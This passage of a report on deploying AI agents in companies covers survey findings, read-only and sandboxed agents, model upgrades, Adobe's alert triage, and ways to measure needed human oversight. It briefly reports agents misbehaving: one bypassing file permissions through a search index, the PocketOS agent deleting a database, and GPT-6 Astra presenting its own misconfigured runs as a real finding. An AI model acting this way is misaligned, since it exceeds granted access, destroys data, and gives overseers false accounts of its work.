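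Teams rely on people partly because automatic feedback is slow or missing. The insurance team may learn about a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Similarly, a company that predicts late payments waits 37 days to find out whether a prediction was right.

### Few agents serve other software

Of the 67 systems in the survey with a reported main user, 35 served employees, 27 served customers and five served other software. Those five make up the 8%. Even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%.

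It was therefore still unusual in 2025 for an agent to act as a component, with other software using its output and nobody reading it. The other 62 systems provide little evidence about how well such a component would work, because an employee who gets a strange answer can ask again or ignore it, while a program that receives a wrong customer number will usually use it.

The 8% may be too low because the question covered only main users. Someone who builds an agent to repair data pipelines might say it serves engineers, even though models and dashboards depend on the tables it changes. A better question for this purpose would be whether a person sees the agent's output before any program acts on it.

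### Agents that maintain software

A few of the interview cases involve the same work as the repair loop. Pan and colleagues merged similar cases in their list to protect confidentiality, so some descriptions may combine details from more than one company.

#### Reading and reporting

One operations agent helps engineers investigate incidents. It writes bug reports and proposes plans, but it cannot change anything in production. It reaches production tools only through wrapper interfaces, which offer a limited set of functions and hide the details of the underlying systems. The system sends simple subtasks to smaller models and harder reasoning to more powerful ones.

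Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. A wrong report can still waste an engineer's time or suggest a harmful repair, but the agent cannot make an outage worse by itself. Read-only agents still need testing, and collecting and labelling test data for them took months.

Read access can also be hard to control. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. For example, an employee may not be allowed to open a salary file, but the agent's search tool may have indexed its contents.

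#### Engineers who carry out the recommendation

In another case, an operations agent recommends an action and engineers carry it out themselves, rather than approving a command that the agent then runs. The agent needs no credential that can change production, so it could not delete a database as the PocketOS agent did. Engineers may also examine an action more closely when they have to perform it, although the study did not test this.

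The disadvantage is delay. If the agent finds the cause of an outage in two minutes but the engineer takes 20 to respond, customers wait 22 minutes.

#### Free exploration in a sandbox

Only one of the 20 cases involved an agent that could explore without a fixed workflow. This agent moves a company's code to a new version of Spark, a system for processing large datasets. It can change and test the code in a sandbox that mirrors the live system. Its changes enter the main codebase only after they pass automated checks.

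This job suits free exploration because the agent can compile the code and run tests after each attempt, and a failed attempt doesn't change the live system. Cleaning invoice data has no comparable test. The team also trained an open-weight model for the work and ran it on the company's own hardware because commercial models would have cost too much at that volume.

### Why a newer model can break a working agent

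Developers adapt an agent's prompts, tools and tests to the behavior of a particular model. A newer model may be more capable overall but behave differently. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its agents' workflows.

If a program expects an agent to reply with only a customer number, it may reject every reply once a newer model adds a sentence explaining its choice. That failure would at least be visible. A newer model might instead start calling several tools at once, which in the welding tests led to wrong answers with no error message.

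The 15 interviewed teams with no set of test tasks had no quick way to detect such changes before release. They relied on methods such as user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Further training adds to the work, because teams have to repeat it whenever they change the underlying model. Teams gave this as one reason for using prompts instead.

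A company can delay the problem by keeping its agent on a fixed model version. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes Zara, an agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week between March and September 2026. The supplier launched new models on 23 April, 7 July and 9 July, but none of these launches affected Zara because micro1 had fixed the model versions it used.

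Researchers can also use the launch dates to check the measurements. If interview scores had jumped on 23 April, the agent's model could not have been the cause, so researchers would have to look for a change in the candidates or the scoring.

Micro1 itself changed Zara's behaviour in three releases. The first, on 12 April, combined a new speech model, a rewritten voice-selection program and a large rewrite of the prompt. If interviews had then become worse, the company would have needed further tests to find out which change was responsible. Staying on a fixed model version also works only until the supplier withdraws it.

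### How far the 2025 findings apply

Participation in the study was voluntary. Pan and colleagues recruited interviewees through their professional networks and at events about agents. They distributed the survey through similar events, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Companies that sell AI products or services, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, supported the research with gifts.

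A more serious limitation is the lack of a comparison group of failed projects. In the study, 16 of 20 working systems used fixed workflows, but failed systems may have used them just as often. The researchers also relied on what teams told them and did not audit the systems. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

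The data are also old for this field. The researchers collected them between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Agents have since become much better at completing whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures how often an agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

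Companies may therefore allow longer runs now than the survey found, but better models don't remove every reason for the limits. The insurance team would still have to wait to learn about mistakes, and an operations agent with write access could still delete the wrong database.

### Adobe's alert triage

In *Agentic Observability*, a report from Adobe, Bharadwaj and Tu (2026) describe a system they built to investigate alerts in the company's online shop, including its checkout and subscription services. The report gives measurements from Adobe's live systems.

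The system uses three agents, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first retrieves logs related to the alert and traces the failed request through other services. The second plans the investigation, consults runbooks and recent code changes, and runs diagnostic tools. The third checks whether the explanation covers all the errors, follows from the logs and leads to a practical repair. If no explanation passes these checks after five rounds, the system reports its best one and marks it as uncertain. The system can also carry out some repairs, such as restarting a job, but humans oversee high-risk ones.

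Over 12 weeks, Bharadwaj and Tu recorded the system's performance on 250 alerts and compared it with how engineers or support staff had handled 250 similar alerts before the system was introduced.

| Measure | Engineers | Support staff | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from alert to diagnosis | 18.4 minutes | 33.2 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Faulty component correctly identified | 82.4% | 55.6% | 88.4% |
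| Initial report within five minutes | 65.2% | 48.4% | 90.4% |

The agents were eight times as fast as the engineers, probably in part because they started immediately. Engineers produced an initial report within five minutes for 65.2% of alerts. If those reports counted as diagnoses, the other alerts must have taken more than 40 minutes on average, since the overall average was 18.4 minutes. Some of that time may have passed before anyone looked at the alert.

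The agents also diagnosed problems faster than engineers. One frequent alert fires when the shop's content system returns badly formatted text. An engineer needs about 8 to 13 minutes to find the faulty text, identify its version and language, and run a program that locates the error. The agents did this in less than two minutes, though an engineer still had to correct and republish the text.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The six-point advantage over engineers could be due to chance, and the two groups handled different alerts at different times. The content alert fired 72 times during the test. If those alerts are among the 250, more than a quarter of the results concern one recurring fault. Bharadwaj and Tu also evaluated their own system. The verified causes came from reviews after each incident, and reviewers who had already read the agents' explanation may have been more inclined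 to agree with it.

Even so, 88.4% is far above the 47% to 56% that the leading models scored on ITBench-AA, although those models are much newer than GPT-4o. The Adobe system's task was easier in several respects. Staff had already connected it to the runbooks and tools for the services it worked on, some alerts recurred, and it apparently had to name only one faulty component. Staff have to repeat that setup for each new kind of alert.

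The system was also slower during some periods with many alerts, because the log service limits how many requests it accepts. A large outage could therefore slow the system when engineers most need it. In rare cases, the agents retrieved no logs.

Bharadwaj and Tu did not measure how long the services took to recover. They argue that faster diagnosis leads directly to faster recovery, but this depends on how quickly an engineer acts on the report. For the 29 or so alerts where the agents named the wrong component, the report may have delayed the repair.

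#### When nobody reads the alert

An Adobe engineer can check the agents' explanation before making a repair. An agent that decides which security alerts people need to see carries a different risk, because people may never check the alerts it dismisses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested an agent on 1,247 security alerts, which it had to classify as attacks or harmless activity.

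CoVe, an existing method, reached an F1 score of only 0.371 with GPT-4.1. The paper's own design, AIDA, did much better with the same model at roughly the same cost, about 11 cents per alert. Of the alerts that AIDA dismissed, 99.3% were harmless. The other seven or so in every 1,000 were real attacks, which a company would have to find some other way.

### Measuring how much supervision an agent needs

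*READY or Not* (2026) proposes that companies measure, before deployment, how much human checking a new agent will need. Neither Adobe's accuracy figure nor Pan and colleagues' survey shows this. A company sets a reliability target and tries different rules for when a person must review the agent's work. It chooses the cheapest rule that meets the target, then confirms the result on cases it did not use to make the choice.

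The paper applied this method to 16 agent systems and 750 cases from clinical audits. Two of the systems were both about 73% accurate without human help, but needed substantially different amounts of oversight to reach the same reliability.

In an invented example of how this can happen, two agents each get 73 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer who checks a case corrects any mistake in it.

- Agent A marks 30 cases as uncertain, and 25 of its 27 errors are among them. If the reviewer checks those 30 cases, 98 of the 100 final answers are right.
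- Agent B's stated confidence is unrelated to its errors. Checking 30 of its cases finds about eight errors, which leaves 81 right answers. To reach 98, the reviewer would have to check about 93 cases.

Real reviewers also miss errors, so both agents would need more checking than this.

A company can start even earlier, with records of how its staff did the work. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) examined a large public log of a purchasing process, from placing an order to paying the supplier. For each situation in the log, it calculated how often staff took the most common next step. That frequency was a good predictor of an agent's accuracy on later cases from the same log.

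For example, if staff paid 98% of the invoices that matched an order, an agent could probably handle that step. If they sent half of the mismatched invoices to the supplier and half to the purchasing department, the agent could not determine what to do from the log alone, and a person should decide. The log can also contain many examples of a situation but very few of a particular decision within it, so a process may look better documented than it is. The method also treats what staff did as correct, even though they may have made the same mistake for years.

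### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether current models could do its employees' jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. A company therefore can't assume that a model with top benchmark scores will meet the standard it expects of its staff.

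*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, in which six models were given 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this does not mean the models completed 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones.

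An agent can report the result of its own error as a real finding, which would be hard to notice in an automated system. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A maintenance agent could similarly cut off its own database query and report that customers had stopped paying.

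Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes the test's average an underestimate of how much of Epoch's work models can do.

The evidence applies only indirectly to agents that maintain company systems. Epoch used a small number of tasks, and many required research judgment or visual design. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is closer to repairing a pipeline.

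### Forecasts and vendor surveys

Widely quoted figures on failed agent projects are weaker evidence than these tests. In June 2025, Gartner, a research and advisory firm, forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. That deadline is still a year away. Even if the forecast proves right, the figure will be hard to interpret, because companies cancel conventional software projects too. A cancelled project may have failed technically, cost too much or been replaced by a better product.

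Vendor-sponsored surveys, such as a September 2026 UK survey on rogue agents, have other weaknesses. A sponsor that sells protection against a problem has a commercial interest in making it look common, and can influence the questions and which results it publicises. "Rogue" could mean anything from sending an unwanted email to deleting a database. Respondents may also be unaware of some incidents in their company or unwilling to report them.

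Even an accurate survey can mislead if it counts companies instead of agent runs. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with 200 agents has an 87% chance of at least one incident, while a company with two agents has a 2% chance. The share of companies reporting an incident would rise as companies added agents, even if no agent became less reliable.
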